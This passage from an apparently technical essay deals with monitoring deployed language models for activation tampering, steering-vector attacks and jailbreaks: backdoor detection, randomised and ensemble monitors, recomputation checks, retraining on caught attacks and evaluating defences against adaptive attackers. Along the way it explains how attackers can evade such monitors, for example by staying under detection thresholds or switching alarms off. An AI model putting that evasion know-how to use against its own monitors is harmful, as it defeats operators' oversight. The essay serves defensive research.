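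This strategy takes too long in general. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits, which can represent any computation of reasonable size, if there are strong methods of hiding how a program works. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they think a trained network could plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense.

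Decision trees with uniformly random inputs can be defended without any learning, by raising an alarm when an input ends at an unusually deep leaf. This check takes about as much computation as running the tree once. Internal monitoring aims for this kind of result, but a counterexample by Thomas Read shows that checking each part separately may not be enough. In Read's backdoored logical formula, every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time on random inputs, so no single gate looks unusual when the trigger arrives.

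Activation tampering differs from the game in two important ways. The game's trigger is random, whereas an intruder may target one customer's request, which helps the intruder. But an operator usually has the clean model and can compare its answer directly with the suspect one, whereas the game's defender doesn't see $f$ when given $f^*$.

### Whether a vector can stay hidden and still work

A steering vector has to change the model's behaviour, which limits how well it can hide. Suppose that a score $g^{\top}h$ measures some behaviour, such as the model's tendency to comply, and has a normal standard deviation of $\sigma_g = \sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma g}$. Steering changes the score by $\alpha\,g^{\top}v$. It also shifts the activation by $d = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$ standard deviations, the signal-to-noise ratio from Fonseca Rivera and Africa. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

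$$|\alpha\,g^{\top}v| \le d\,\sigma_g.$$

To move the behaviour score by 6 standard deviations, an attacker has to shift the activation by a Mahalanobis distance of at least 6. In 4,096 dimensions, a Mahalanobis detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% misses nearly all shifts of distance 6. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor that measures the behaviour score directly catches nearly all attacks that move the score by 6 standard deviations, whichever vector the attacker uses, because an attack has to move the score to succeed.

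This suggests building monitors around the behaviours an operator most wants to protect, as well as around known vectors. The operator has to list those behaviours, and the calculation assumes that one linear score captures each of them, which may not hold because of the layers after the injection. The operator must also measure normal variation on similar requests. Otherwise, an attack on refusal can fall within that variation and go undetected, as in the *SteeringFrames* experiment.

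Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the limit on overlap with the refusal direction and had to stay below it. In the one setting they tried, the attacker kept only about 3% of the attack's gain. This attacker could only change words in a data set, so an intruder who writes vectors directly would have more freedom.

### Secrecy, variety and recomputation

Designs tend to leak, so secrecy is most useful when the operator can easily replace the secret, as with a random seed that can be changed every day. Gluch and colleagues define a defence in which the attacker receives the model and the rule for flagging inputs, but not the private string that determines the rule's random choices.

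An activation monitor could have ten detectors and choose one at random for each request. If an attack gets past seven of the ten, a tampered request has a 30% chance of raising an alarm, and ten such requests have a 97% chance of raising at least one. Random choice does not help against an attack that gets past all ten. Tramèr also warns that randomised defences are notoriously hard to evaluate.

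Using several detectors together helps only to the extent that they miss different attacks. If two detectors miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each misses 20%, they jointly miss 4% when their errors are independent and about 14% when the correlation is 0.6.

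Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for such differences among seven safeguards against jailbreaks. Two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model succeeded on many of the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. When they attacked each safeguard separately, no pair's correlation was clearly different from 0.62, partly because some requests are easier to get answered. Where the data were precise enough to compare, more attacks succeeded against the full set of safeguards than estimates from their individual results implied, and the full set refused 83% of harmless test prompts instead of the expected 60%. An operator should therefore test the assembled system, even if every part has passed its own test.

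An attacker gains much less from knowing how a trusted recomputation works, because the prompt and the weights determine the correct activations. The attacker can still make changes that fall within the rounding tolerance or tamper with requests that nobody rechecks, so the operator only has to keep secret which requests it will recheck.

### Turning an attack into a training example

A monitor that misses an attack may catch it after an update. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six kinds of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each, had a language model write 1,000 similar prompts per kind, and fine-tuned a text classifier on those prompts. The attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of jailbreak and more than 15 for variants the classifier hadn't seen.

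These are large improvements from very few examples, but Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance, and an attacker who studied the updated classifier might do better. The researchers also assumed that someone could recognise a successful jailbreak from the model's output. Activation tampering may leave the output looking ordinary, so noticing the attack could take much longer than retraining the monitor.

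If a monitor is updated only when it raises an alarm, it may not learn from the attacks it misses. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a guardrail called *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adapts only when an input looks out of distribution, so harmful content that resembles ordinary traffic may never reach its training data.

Random rechecks don't have this blind spot. If the operator rechecks 1% of requests, it will take 100 tampered requests on average before one is rechecked. If the operator stored the full activations from both runs, subtracting the recheck's activations from the original's at the injection layer gives $\alpha v$, the attacker's vector at the strength used. The designer can then add that vector to clean runs at many strengths and layers to make as many labelled examples as needed.

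Suppose an attacker tampers with ten requests a day and retraining takes two days. The operator needs about ten days to find the attack, so the attacker tampers with about 120 requests before the update. Doubling the recheck rate would protect about 50 of them, while instant retraining would protect 20.

After each update, the operator should reset the threshold and retest the monitor on older attacks. The operator should also repeat the tests by adaptive attackers, because a result against the old monitor doesn't apply to the new one.

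### Reporting results by attacker knowledge

A single detection rate can't describe a monitor whose performance depends on what the attacker knows. *CounterSteer* tests its defence against prompt injection at three levels of knowledge, which correspond to the last three rows of this table:

| Attacker | What the attacker has | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | No knowledge of the monitor | Whether it catches attacks that are merely new |
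| Querying | The ability to try attacks and see the outcome | Protection against a patient outsider |
| Rebuilding | The design and the model's weights, enough to build a similar monitor | Whether hiding the exact monitor helps |
| Fully informed | The exact monitor and its threshold | How well it works without secrecy |

If the detection rate drops sharply between the last two rows, much of the protection depends on secrecy. A tester can also define levels of attacker knowledge between those two. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who knows the detection method but not the defender's private prompts or random seed.

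The report should also state which layers and tokens the attacker can alter, how many requests they can make, and whether they can see alarms. An intruder who controls the monitor's process can switch the alarms off, which detection rates don't account for.

Only attacks that still work should count, so Haselhorst and colleagues exclude those that evade detection by destroying their own backdoor. The tester should also show that the same attack method succeeds when no monitor is running. Otherwise, a high detection rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

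Evaluations should also test more than one attack method and state how much effort went into each. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of a separate model that classified prompts and answers, one method succeeded in only 3% of attacks, while another succeeded in 19% with a thirtieth of the search budget.

Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed probes that Google DeepMind has deployed, set a good example by stating that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.
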